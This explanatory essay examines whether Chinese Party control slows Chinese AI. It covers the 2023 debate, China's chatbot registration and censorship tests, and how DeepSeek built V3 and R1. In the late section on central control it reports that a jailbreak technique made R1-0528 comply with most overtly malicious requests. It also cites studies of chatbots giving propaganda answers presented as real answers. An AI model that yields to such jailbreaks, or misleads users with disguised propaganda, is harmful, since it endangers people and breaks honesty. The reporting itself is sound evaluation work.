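# Does Party control slow Chinese AI? Opinion before and after DeepSeek

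## The 2023 argument that China's controls hold its AI back

Since 2023, analysts in the United States have argued over whether one-party rule slows Chinese artificial intelligence (AI). The Chinese Communist Party (the Party) censors public speech, tightly controls private companies and has written unusually detailed rules for AI. The more those controls hold Chinese developers back, the less the United States risks its lead by adopting rules that slow its own developers. Policymakers still reason this way. In 2026 President Donald Trump called off the signing of an order on government testing of powerful AI models hours before the ceremony. He explained that "We're leading China" and that he wanted nothing to get in the way of that lead (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

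The argument is about large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce text. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on one. The Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* explains that earlier machine-learning systems each did a single task, whereas LLMs are general-purpose. The same model can translate, write code or answer a question about history.

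Developers train an LLM by having it repeatedly predict the next fragment of a text. After each error, they adjust its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 forerunner of ChatGPT, took roughly 300 billion trillion operations. To handle this much arithmetic, developers use hundreds or thousands of specialised chips that do many multiplications at once. Most developers want chips designed by the American firm Nvidia. Since October 2022, US export controls have limited sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) polices online content and registers public AI services.

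### The warnings of spring 2023

In March 2023, Elon Musk and other technology figures signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, objected that a pause would "simply benefit China" (Prakash 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*). Schmidt had expressed similar views in 2021. While chairing a US government commission on AI and national security, he attacked the European Union's draft AI law, as Techzine's *Ex-Google CEO says EU’s AI bill is a big setback for Europe* reported. He also said that year that China was not busy stopping things because of regulation. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, told Fortune (2023) that America would lose out if it slowed down.

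Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, said at a conference in May that the United States was in a "relatively precarious position" and had to move fastest, Fox News reported. Wang had a commercial interest. Semafor's *The 26-year-old CEO who became Washington’s AI whisperer* (2023) describes his lucrative government contracts and his hawkish views on China. On the same panel, the actor and investor Ashton Kutcher pointed out that the Party could not tolerate unpredictable output, and that preventing it might make Chinese models worse. Kutcher nonetheless thought the United States would lose if it pulled back too quickly. So people were already discussing the idea that censorship handicaps Chinese AI, and they could hold it without concluding that regulation was safe.

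The best-known warning came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at a Senate hearing on 16 May. According to the transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Senator Peter Welch, who wanted a new agency for AI, asked what perils Congress should bear in mind in creating one. Altman answered that it might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". Earlier in the hearing he had asked for such an agency himself, with the power to grant and revoke licences for models above a certain level of capability, so his remark about China was advice on how to design regulation. By May 2025 his emphasis had changed. He told the Senate that the American lead was "not a huge amount of time" and asked for regulation that "does not slow us down", Fortune (2025) reported.

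### A lag of years, and where it came from

Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding answered these warnings in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, an essay published in *Foreign Affairs* on 2 June 2023. Toner worked at CSET, Georgetown University's research centre on security and emerging technology. Xiao and Ding were political scientists who had just finished a study of Chinese LLMs.

They first argued that China trailed by "years, not months", and wrote that Chinese researchers they had spoken to put the lag at two or three years at least. They then gave two cautionary examples, WuDao 2.0 and Ernie Bot. WuDao 2.0, which the state-sponsored Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) announced in 2021, supposedly had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. Ding and Xiao (2023) had already reported in *Recent Trends in China’s Large Language Model Landscape* that WuDao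 2.0 was a series of separate models, including a language model and an image generator, and that no paper clearly described the 1.75-trillion-parameter system. Ernie Bot was the search company Baidu's response to ChatGPT. Baidu showed only prerecorded examples at the launch in March 2023 and lost $3 billion in market value, Prakash noted. Early users found that the bot struggled with basic mathematics and translation.

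The number itself was less certain than it appeared. In April 2023, Ding and Xiao judged the top Chinese models "not far behind" the best Western ones. Within a year of GPT-3's announcement, Huawei had released a model with more parameters, and the English version of Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 had set a record on SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding. In June, Ding said in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, an interview with the magazine *Asterisk*, that Chinese labs had needed one and a half to two years to match GPT-3.

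Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. The April study covered models from 2020 to 2022, and how long Chinese labs took to match a 2020 model is a poor guide to how far they were behind the best American model in mid-2023. Ding also found no sign that any of the 26 Chinese models had been trained on human ratings of a model's answers, a method that had helped turn GPT-3 into ChatGPT. Still, "years" could mean anything from one and a half to more than three, and the upper end rested on conversations with researchers the essay did not name.

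The second step in the argument was that Chinese labs depended on foreign research. They were what the industry calls fast followers, labs that reproduce what a leader has shown to be possible. Toner and her co-authors compared them to a cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, who slows when the leaders slow. According to Ding, the best Chinese labs had to meet targets for making money, so they invested in an approach only after OpenAI or DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had proved it. As an example of the strain this caused, the essay cited a literature review by BAAI with nearly a hundred co-authors, which came out seven months after a similar one from Stanford and was found to have more than ten plagiarised sections.

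This step is important to the argument because it implies that an American slowdown would slow China too. It gives less reason to think the American lead is large, since a country that follows another can stay close behind.

Chinese developers also relied on imported chips, because domestic factories could make only chips several generations old. Toner, Xiao and Ding counted 17 Chinese models trained on Nvidia hardware and three on Chinese hardware. One of the three was PanGu-α, which Huawei trained on 2,048 of its own processors and seems to have cut short. According to Ding and Xiao, the team stopped at 796 petaFLOP/s-days of computing (one petaFLOP/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day). GPT-3 had used 3,650. The e-commerce company Alibaba also cut the training of its PLUG model from a planned 120 days to 35. But two other Chinese models in the same study, Inspur's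 Yuan 1.0 and Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, used roughly as much computing as GPT-3.

All four models date from 2021, before the export controls. They are evidence that Chinese labs depended on Nvidia and that some ran short of computing power, but not of what effect the controls would have. In mid-2023 Chinese groups could still legally rent the restricted chips from American cloud companies. The China Project's *ChatGPT and China* also listed the export controls among the obstacles to Chinese AI, but warned that the American approach might eventually make Chinese companies stronger.

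The economic part of the argument had the least support, and the essay gave no figures for it. According to the essay, a slowdown and a wave of regulatory scrutiny were pushing Chinese startups to base themselves overseas, where they could raise foreign money and escape both Beijing's rules and Washington's restrictions.

### Censorship and rules

Only the last two steps concern Party control directly. Users can steer an LLM to any subject, and even its developers don't understand its inner workings well enough to block one topic without affecting others. The essay argues that every developer must therefore trade usefulness against the risk of a forbidden answer. Mistakes can have severe consequences in China, so companies there put caution ahead of usefulness.

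Ding said that filtering during training can never be perfect, so a Chinese company also has to screen what the finished model produces, "a huge burden" that OpenAI did not have. He expected many companies to avoid the problem by selling to businesses instead of the public.

The evidence was anecdotal. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that China's LLMs are not even allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine recall 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests. XiaoIce, a chatbot from a Microsoft spinout, would not discuss the protests or the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, and some users thought it had become less capable over time. Ernie Bot gave journalists canned answers about Xi. These are all observations of chatbots in public use, and none of them measures how censorship affected the underlying models in mathematics or programming, where few questions touch on politics.

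One set of rules had applied to online services using generative AI since January 2023. It required providers to "dispel rumors" that spread through their products, which made companies answerable for output that contradicted the Party line. Draft rules from April would also have required developers to verify that their training data and output were true. That is close to impossible for a technology that learns from text scraped in bulk from the web. Toner, Xiao and Ding thought such a heavy-handed approach could prove "a real impediment". Ding predicted the same month that Beijing would relax the data requirements but keep the burden of political censorship, and the CAC did soften the draft in July.

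### What followed for American policy

Toner, Xiao and Ding concluded that fear of China should not keep the United States from regulating AI. They recalled the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American officials based policy on inflated estimates of Soviet strength. They argued that Washington needed legislation to make its existing voluntary frameworks enforceable.

The essay allowed that Chinese AI might yet "turn a corner". It also said that carefully designed regulation need not obstruct innovation, so American rules might not slow development at all. But it argued that even if the rules did slow American companies, China was in no position to surge ahead. That argument depends on the length of the American lead. A licensing system that delayed American developers by six months would leave most of a three-year lead intact but almost none of a seven-month one. The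 essay didn't estimate how much regulation would slow American companies, and if China was several years behind, it hardly needed to.

Ding also made an argument that did not rest on the lag between models. In September 2023 he told the Senate intelligence committee that analysts pay too much attention to which country invents a technology and too little to diffusion, its spread through the whole economy. He drew on two suggestive historical examples. In the late nineteenth century the United States invented relatively little but put European advances such as chemical engineering to wide use, and it prospered. After 1945 the Soviet Union had excellent scientists but struggled to get their work into its factories.

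In his written testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) found a "diffusion deficit" in China. He sorted the indicators of the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a United Nations agency's ranking of countries, into two groups and averaged the ranks in each.

| Average world rank, 2020 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation capacity | 13.8 | 11.9 |
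| Diffusion capacity | 47.2 | 26.9 |

China also trailed in cloud computing, which more than 85 percent of American firms used in 2018, over twice the Chinese rate. It had 29 universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, against 159 in the United States. Mobile payments had spread very fast in China, but they required little skill from users and did not have to displace an entrenched credit-card system. Ding expected AI to spread more like cloud computing, which needs trained engineers in every firm that adopts it. An article in the China Leadership Monitor likewise argued that a focus on innovation exaggerates China's challenge to American technological leadership, and cited as an example a report that Schmidt had co-written.

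If Ding was right, China could match American models and still gain less from them. In his testimony, he repeated that American rules would not let China race ahead. He presented this as an argument about long-run economic growth that applies less to military power and does not predict who will build the most capable model. Much of the data behind it predated ChatGPT. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that later surveys of AI adoption in the two countries contradict one another, and *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion* (Culbreth, 2026) cites an analyst who regards diffusion as China's own priority. Ding has kept his view, saying in *China vs. USA* (2026), an interview with the *South China Morning Post*, that a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades would settle the contest.

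### Unable to race, or unwilling

People who say that Party control will hold back Chinese AI may mean either of two things. The capacity claim is that censorship, regulation and political control slow Chinese developers. The willingness claim is that the Party would choose not to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work, because it could threaten the Party's rule.

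A Chinese model close to the best in the world, such as the one the company DeepSeek released in January 2025, counts against the capacity claim. It is little evidence against the willingness claim, since a government might welcome a strong chatbot and still not want a system it could not control. The forum post *Regulate or Compete?* lists the two considerations separately, one being that China is behind the United States and the other that it "doesn't prioritize AI leadership at all costs".

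Toner, Xiao and Ding made only the capacity claim. Their passage on censorship comes closest to the other claim, because it describes a government that accepts worse products in exchange for control. But they treated this as a burden on companies and never argued that Beijing would give up powerful AI. If anything, Ding and Xiao's work from April suggested the opposite. They described BAAI as apparently China's most ambitious initiative aimed explicitly at AGI, and BAAI's sponsors included the science ministry and Beijing's municipal Party committee.

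Other American observers did not take Chinese restraint for granted either. Three days before the essay appeared, CNAS's *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), a commentary from a Washington think tank, compared the danger from Chinese AI to the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, in which weak safety measures and authoritarian bungling made a reactor accident far worse. This warning is compatible with the view that China was behind in AI, since a country can be reckless with a technology without leading in it.

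## What China's rules and censorship demanded of developers

When Toner, Xiao and Ding warned in June 2023 that regulation could hold Chinese developers back, the strictest rules they were considering were still a draft. The CAC had published it on 11 April and took comments until 10 May, according to Sun and Zeng's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*. The final version, the Interim Measures, was milder and came out in July, about six weeks after the essay. DeepSeek released its R1 model eighteen months later. Chinese developers therefore never had to work under the April text, and the capacity claim has to be judged by the rules that replaced it.

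### From the April draft to the July rules

A team that included Toner translated the draft rules into English as DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The draft would have required developers to guarantee truthful data and output, but the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) required them only to make an effort to ensure both.

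| | April 2023 draft | July 2023 Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Ensure truth and accuracy | Take effective measures to increase truth and accuracy |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Take effective measures to increase accuracy and reliability |
| Who must register | Every generative AI service for the public | Services able to sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| After a forbidden answer | Retrain the model within three months | Retrain the model and report the case, with no deadline |
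| Penalties | Suspension, plus a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Suspension, with fines only under other laws |
| Research not offered to the public | No explicit exemption | Exempt |
| Politics | Output must reflect "Socialist Core Values" | Services must uphold "Core Socialist Values" |

The research exemption matters most to the capacity claim. A Chinese lab can train a model, test it and use it internally without registering anything, as long as it doesn't offer the model to the public in mainland China. The July text may only have made this exemption explicit, since the draft's Chinese wording can also be read as covering only companies that serve the public. The political requirement hardly changed, as Ding had predicted.

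The Carnegie Endowment, in a July 2025 paper on the history of Chinese AI policy, called the pushback against the draft unprecedented. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing softer wording, and Baidu quietly lobbied for similar changes. The economy was weak, with youth unemployment at 21.3 percent in June 2023, and China's economic planning agency signed the final rules second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies. Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese scholar of AI law, titled an analysis of the new rules "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," a phrase common in Party circles.

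### What a company has to do to register

Since 15 August 2023, the Interim Measures have required companies to assess a chatbot's safety and file the chatbot with the CAC before opening it to the Chinese public. The measures don't specify the safety test. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, specified it in February 2024 in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), which Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and the startup Zhipu helped to draft.

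The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are classed as violations of socialist core values, which range from inciting subversion and harming the image of the state to promoting terrorism or pornography. The rest are discrimination, commercial offences such as copyright infringement, violations of individual rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. Western companies also test for many of these risks.

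To register a chatbot, a startup first needs a bank of test questions covering all 31 risks. The standard recommends at least 2,000 questions. The startup draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be free of every listed risk. The model has to pass this check three times, once with human reviewers, once with a keyword search and once with a classifier (a model trained to sort texts into categories). The check applies to the model's raw output, so filtering the answers afterwards doesn't help.

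To test refusals, the startup then writes at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and another 500 that it should answer, and draws at least 300 from each set. If it draws 300 from each, the chatbot must refuse at least 285 of the forbidden questions and at most 15 of the permitted ones.

Because the rules limit how many permitted questions a model may refuse, a company can't pass with a chatbot that avoids politics altogether. The permitted set must include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, so the model has to tell acceptable questions about the Chinese state from forbidden ones. It also has to exceed the minimum refusal rate for forbidden questions to pass reliably. A model with a true refusal rate of exactly 95 percent would fail more than 40 percent of tests that use a random sample of 300 questions.

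The company does most of the work before the test. It has to check each source of training data and drop any in which more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It then filters the remaining data, and at least 96 percent of a hand-checked sample of at least 4,000 items must be clean. It keeps a list of about 10,000 forbidden keywords and updates it weekly. It fine-tunes the model (trains it further on selected examples) to correct bad answers. Once the service is running, the company screens what users type, suspends those who repeatedly enter forbidden material, and employs enough monitors for the size of the service. If it builds on another company's model, that model must be registered too, which rules out most foreign ones.

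The company can run the tests itself or hire an assessor. Its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal matters sign the report, which goes to the regulator. According to Carnegie, specialised CAC teams also audit companies and concentrate on politically sensitive questions.

A company that fails part of the test may report this if it explains why and sets out a plan to comply. The overall result is then "partially met", and the standard lets the regulator decide what happens next. If a registered chatbot later produces illegal content, the company must stop it, retrain the model and report the case. Regulators can warn the company and order corrections, and they can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious.

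The thresholds let a chatbot answer up to 15 of 300 forbidden questions, which may seem lax. Carnegie suggests that officials have come to see chatbots as less dangerous than social media. A chatbot's forbidden answer about Tiananmen reaches one user, whereas a viral post can reach millions.

### What censorship costs

ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* recounts that, after Ernie Bot's poor start, the Stanford China scholar Xu Chenggang predicted that censorship made Chinese LLMs in general unlikely to "approach the level of ChatGPT". The prediction proved wrong in January 2025, when R1, which was subject to Chinese censorship, performed about as well as leading American models. Chinese models might still have been even better without censorship. In February 2025, the online magazine Domino Theory described the economic cost of Chinese censorship as difficult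 to measure, and nobody has trained the same model both with and without the Party's rules.

The closest comparison comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department. CAISI found that R1-0528, the May 2025 update of R1, was the most censored Chinese model it had tested. But the update beat the original R1 on seven of eight tests of ability and did slightly worse on the eighth, a multilingual test of general knowledge. It solved 44.6 percent of the problems in a software-engineering test, against 25.4 percent for the original, and 73.3 percent in a mathematics competition, against 58.3 percent. DeepSeek had changed other things about the model too, so these results don't show that censorship did no harm. But if it did harm the model's reasoning, four months of ordinary progress more than made up for it.

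In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The best American model did better on almost every test, and the gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where it solved over 20 percent more tasks. Political questions hardly come up in either field, so censorship is unlikely to explain that gap.

Perplexity, an American AI search company, tried to remove the censorship from R1. Its staff identified about 300 subjects that the model avoided, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. They collected 40,000 user prompts that had triggered censored responses and retrained the model to answer them. The resulting model, *R1 1776*, answered the sensitive questions in a test of over 1,000 examples, and its scores in mathematics and reasoning stayed the same. If the censorship had weakened R1's reasoning, removing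 it should have raised those scores. The results suggest that the refusals are separate from the skills that make a model useful for mathematics or programming. However, Perplexity was testing its own product, and the tests don't measure any harm from filtering the original training data.

Users could see R1 censor itself because it writes out its reasoning before it answers. ChinaFile describes how, on sensitive questions, the chatbot would work towards an accurate answer, then stop, delete everything it had written and decline to reply.

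Evidence that censorship makes Chinese models less honest is much easier to find. In CAISI's September tests, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Party narratives as the American models did. Researchers at the University of Southern California put more than 600 sensitive questions to R1. It left fewer than 2 percent unanswered, but over 11 percent of its answers did not match the question or the model's own reasoning. Siyi Zhou, one of the researchers, told ChinaFile that the more common problem was "soft censorship", in which a reply reads like an answer but may be pure propaganda.

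Other tests found far more refusals. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* summarises a 2026 study in the journal *PNAS Nexus* that put 145 political questions to nine models. The Chinese models refused 30 to 60 percent of the time and the Western ones at most 3 percent. The two studies used different questions and models, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Results also depend on where a model runs, because much of DeepSeek's censorship applies only in its official app and website.

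Censorship affects Chinese speakers most. Answers from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI judged the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025, agreed with about 26 percent of the Party's talking points when it was asked in Chinese and 7 percent in English. Many foreign customers never notice the censorship. Carl Franzen, an editor at the technology site VentureBeat, told ChinaFile that businesses want a chatbot for questions such as "Where is my order?"

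Yaqiu Wang, a researcher on free expression at the University of Chicago, thinks this dismissal is short-sighted, because censorship shapes the training data and falsehoods can spread to subjects unrelated to politics. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lends this some support, since it found propaganda in R1's answers about culture and lifestyle too. The propaganda may also be harder to remove than Perplexity's results suggest. In tests described in the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*, developers who built on Chinese models struggled to get rid of the official line. A slanted model can still be excellent at mathematics, so these findings bear more on whether people should trust Chinese models than on whether China can build strong ones.

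Compliance also takes staff and time that a company could otherwise use for research, though nobody has published a good estimate of how much. But Domino Theory notes that by blocking Google, Facebook and other foreign services, China let domestic companies grow without their strongest competitors. The Interim Measures allow the authorities to block foreign AI services in the same way, so the net effect of Party control on a Chinese developer's revenue could even be positive.

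CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June 2026, was about as capable as one OpenAI had released six months earlier. This lag reflects every disadvantage Chinese developers have, including their shortage of chips, along with whatever they gain by following others. Censorship probably accounts for a small part of it.

### Loosening when behind, tightening when ahead

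The 2023 rules might also have been a temporary concession. Carnegie argues that the Party relaxes its control over technology companies when it thinks China is behind and the economy needs help, and reasserts it when it feels strong. On this account, Beijing let AI companies do much as they liked from 2017 to early 2020. It cracked down once it was confident in China's lead in facial recognition and growth was rebounding, reaching 8.4 percent in 2021. It stopped the payments company Ant Group's stock-market listing at the last minute and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. ChatGPT and a slowing economy then led Beijing to relax control again and issue the Interim Measures. R1 later restored the leadership's confidence.

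If that is right, Chinese success in AI would bring back the controls that the 2023 essay warned about. But Carnegie based its account on these events, so they can't also be used to test it.

The registration figures are weak evidence that regulators became more lenient. The CAC registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, but the rules were in force for only four and a half months of 2023, so the monthly rate rose from about 14 to about 20. More companies may also have applied. Carnegie reads the increase as a sign that officials had grown confident they could control what chatbots say. If so, looser treatment accompanied effective censorship.

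After R1, the state tightened its control over DeepSeek. Carnegie cites March 2025 reports by the news site The Information that authorities in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, were screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders. Officials told headhunters to stop approaching its staff, and some employees handed over their passports because they might know state secrets. The authorities also told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

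Unlike censorship, these controls are meant to keep a company's knowledge in the country as a national asset. Screening investors could cost DeepSeek money, and travel restrictions could cut its researchers off from colleagues abroad. Keeping headhunters away, though, helps the company hold on to its team.

For the industry overall, the evidence of tightening is weaker. In March 2025 regulators adopted rules that require labels on AI-generated content. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard based on TC260-003, took effect that November with the same thresholds of 90, 95 and 5 percent. It extended the tests to every language a service supports and added rules for models that run on a user's device. DeepSeek was among the companies that drafted it. CSET, which translated the standard, thinks it is unclear whether regulators can enforce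 the stricter parts while Chinese companies are competing fiercely and releasing new models quickly.

Events in 2026 fit the cycle even less well. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, listed in Hong Kong in January, the first major Chinese AI developer to go public. CAISI reports that its market value rose from $7 billion to $65 billion by July and that it planned a second listing in Shanghai. In 2020, by contrast, regulators halted Ant Group's listing. Carnegie had allowed for something like this. It noted that in 2025, for the first time since 2017, technological confidence and economic growth were pushing policy in opposite directions, and it did not predict which would have more influence. So far, the need for growth seems to have protected most of the industry, except DeepSeek.

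### The case for central control

Some writers now count central control as a strength. In *Why China Will Rule AI*, Gardels (2026) argues that open societies have no institution that can control AI systems capable of escaping their limits. Gardels writes that legislators are slow, company leaders have a commercial interest in the rules they ask for, and President Trump dismissed the worries as a "hoax". In Gardels's view, the Party has the authority to act and will stop any machine that threatens its rule. The essay cites a September 2026 article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, which lists the dangers AI poses to China, including political rumours, automated hacking and espionage.

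Gardels is writing about who can govern AI, not who can build it fastest, and even there the Party's record is mixed. The Party has shown it can make every major Chinese chatbot avoid certain subjects. But in 2023 it weakened its own rules under pressure from companies and a poor economy, which is hard to reconcile with Gardels's description of a government taking the reins "with few qualms".

Chinese developers control what their models say about politics, but they have much less control over other uses. When CAISI used a common technique for getting around safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. GLM-5.2 did better in 2026 and refused most malicious hacking requests, but it still answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did. DeepSeek and Z.ai also publish their models' parameters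 for anyone to download. Perplexity retrained R1 for its own purposes within weeks, and the Party cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

Chen's article also gives reason to doubt that a chatbot's slip reaches only one person. He reported that more than 500 million people in China were using AI products by June 2026, and warned that hostile groups could use such tools to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk. Anyone can post a chatbot's output on social media, where it spreads like any other text. If officials come to see chatbots mainly as a source of rumours, they will have a reason to tighten the rules whether or not they think China is ahead.

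## What DeepSeek showed, and how Washington reacted

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025. A reasoning model works through a problem in written steps before it answers. OpenAI had shown the first such models only four months earlier, and R1 roughly matched the best of them in mathematics and programming contests. If China had trailed by years, DeepSeek should not have been able to do this so soon. But the way DeepSeek did it also supports parts of the 2023 essay.

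### How DeepSeek built the models

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each fragment of text, which saves a great deal of computing. According to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion fragments with 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek estimated would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

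DeepSeek's cost figure for V3 covers only the final training run, though many people took it for the price of building a model like V3. DeepSeek itself noted that the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips.

The number of hours is credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) calculates about 2.5 million, using the usual relation between a model's size and the computing it needs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that V3 took about a sixth as much computing as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 21 months earlier. DeepSeek could draw on what the field had learned in the meantime.

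To make R1, the company's researchers started with the version of V3 that had not yet been trained as a chatbot. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by Daya Guo and colleagues, describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, trained purely by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and the training program rewards what works. The researchers chose problems whose answers a computer could check. In mathematics, a program compared the model's final answer with the correct one, and in programming, it ran the model's code on test cases. The model was also rewarded for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format, but nobody showed it how to reason.

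R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question, and the training program scored each answer against the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

$r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all 16 rewards. The program then made answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. Suppose four answers are right, with a reward of 1, and twelve are wrong, with a reward of 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a base model that can already sometimes solve hard problems.

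Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's success rate on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. Its answers also mixed Chinese with English and were hard to read. For R1, the team added examples of readable reasoning and further rounds of training. DeepSeek later put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, again assuming $2 per chip-hour.

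| Test | V3 | R1 | OpenAI's o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics), % | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Codeforces (programming contests), rating | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software), % | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science), % | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code), % | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts), % | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

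DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to use from mainland China. R1 matched o1 on contest problems, which a program can mark, but answered far fewer factual questions correctly.

### A hedge fund's money

High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm, funded DeepSeek. Liang Wenfeng, who co-founded the fund, set up DeepSeek in 2023. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the export controls began.

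Ding had attributed Chinese labs' caution to their need to make money, but DeepSeek had no outside investors to satisfy and no urgent need for customers. Liang told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem, and that money never had been.

Ding may well have been right about the typical Chinese lab. But one exception was enough to matter, especially as DeepSeek published R1's parameters and described its methods, which other labs could then use. By October 2026, a wider group of Chinese developers was increasingly matching DeepSeek's advances, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-run China Daily.

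### Counting the lag

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek previewed R1 ten weeks later, on 20 November, and released the full model a little over four months after o1's preview. The finished version of o1, which is the one in the table, dates from 17 December, less than five weeks before R1's release.

Four months is probably the fairest of these figures, since that is how long DeepSeek took to release a comparable model after OpenAI had shown that one was possible. Epoch AI rates models on a single scale that combines many tests. R1 scores 139, between o1-mini (137), a smaller model released alongside o1's preview, and the finished o1 (143). The people Toner, Xiao and Ding spoke to in 2023 had put the lag at two or three years, six to nine times as long.

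The example makes China look somewhat closer to OpenAI than it was. OpenAI had worked on o1 in private before unveiling it in September, and in December, a month before DeepSeek matched o1 with R1, it announced a stronger successor called o3.

From 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's scale, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. So the essay's estimate of a two- or three-year gap was probably too high even when it appeared, and R1 made the error obvious.

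### Borrowed research and chips

The essay's claim about borrowed research held up better. OpenAI proved that reasoning models worked, and DeepSeek reproduced the result, as a fast follower would. V3 may also have learned more directly from OpenAI. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that V3's training data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, although they say they didn't add such text on purpose.

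But OpenAI had not published its method, so DeepSeek had to develop one. The scoring formula above came from DeepSeek's earlier work. The essay had compared Chinese labs to cyclists in a slipstream, but R1 showed that one of them could do original research once it knew what goal to pursue.

On chips, R1 supported the essay's claim that Chinese labs depended on Nvidia. It is weak evidence on whether export controls work, because DeepSeek trained on chips that the first controls allowed. The October 2022 rules covered chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculates about as fast as its best chip of the time but exchanges data more slowly. Washington restricted the H800 a year later. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (Heim), RAND's Lennart Heim attributes these chips, which "enabled DeepSeek's rise", to specification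 errors in the 2022 rules.

DeepSeek's engineers put much effort into moving data between chips, which had taken about as long as the calculations. They reorganised the work so that the two happened at once, and wrote low-level code for the transfers. Some of this would have been worth doing on any chip, but the work suggests that Chinese labs can make up for part of a hardware handicap with good engineering.

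Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones in 2025 even if the controls were working. He argued that a country short of chips, like a factory with few production lines, can still make one flagship product but can't make it in bulk or try out many others. He put American computing capacity at roughly ten times China's, and thought the controls would hurt more as training runs grew. The controls also had serious gaps. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about three million chip dies for Huawei through a proxy company, equivalent to about a million Nvidia H100 chips.

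On this account, the controls mostly limit how many experiments Chinese labs can run and how many customers they can serve, and test scores would show little of either effect.

### Why estimates of the gap differ

Since R1, estimates of the American lead have ranged from just over a month to about eight months.

Some measures compare the models' scores instead of estimating a lag in months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the distance between the best American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely". Business Today (2026) gives the report's figure for March 2026 as 2.7 percent, and China Daily reported around 3 percent in October. A small difference in score can still mean a long lag. On Epoch's scale, the best models scored around 150 in late 2025 and the frontier was rising by 14 points a year, so a model six months behind would trail by 7 points, which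 is less than 5 percent.

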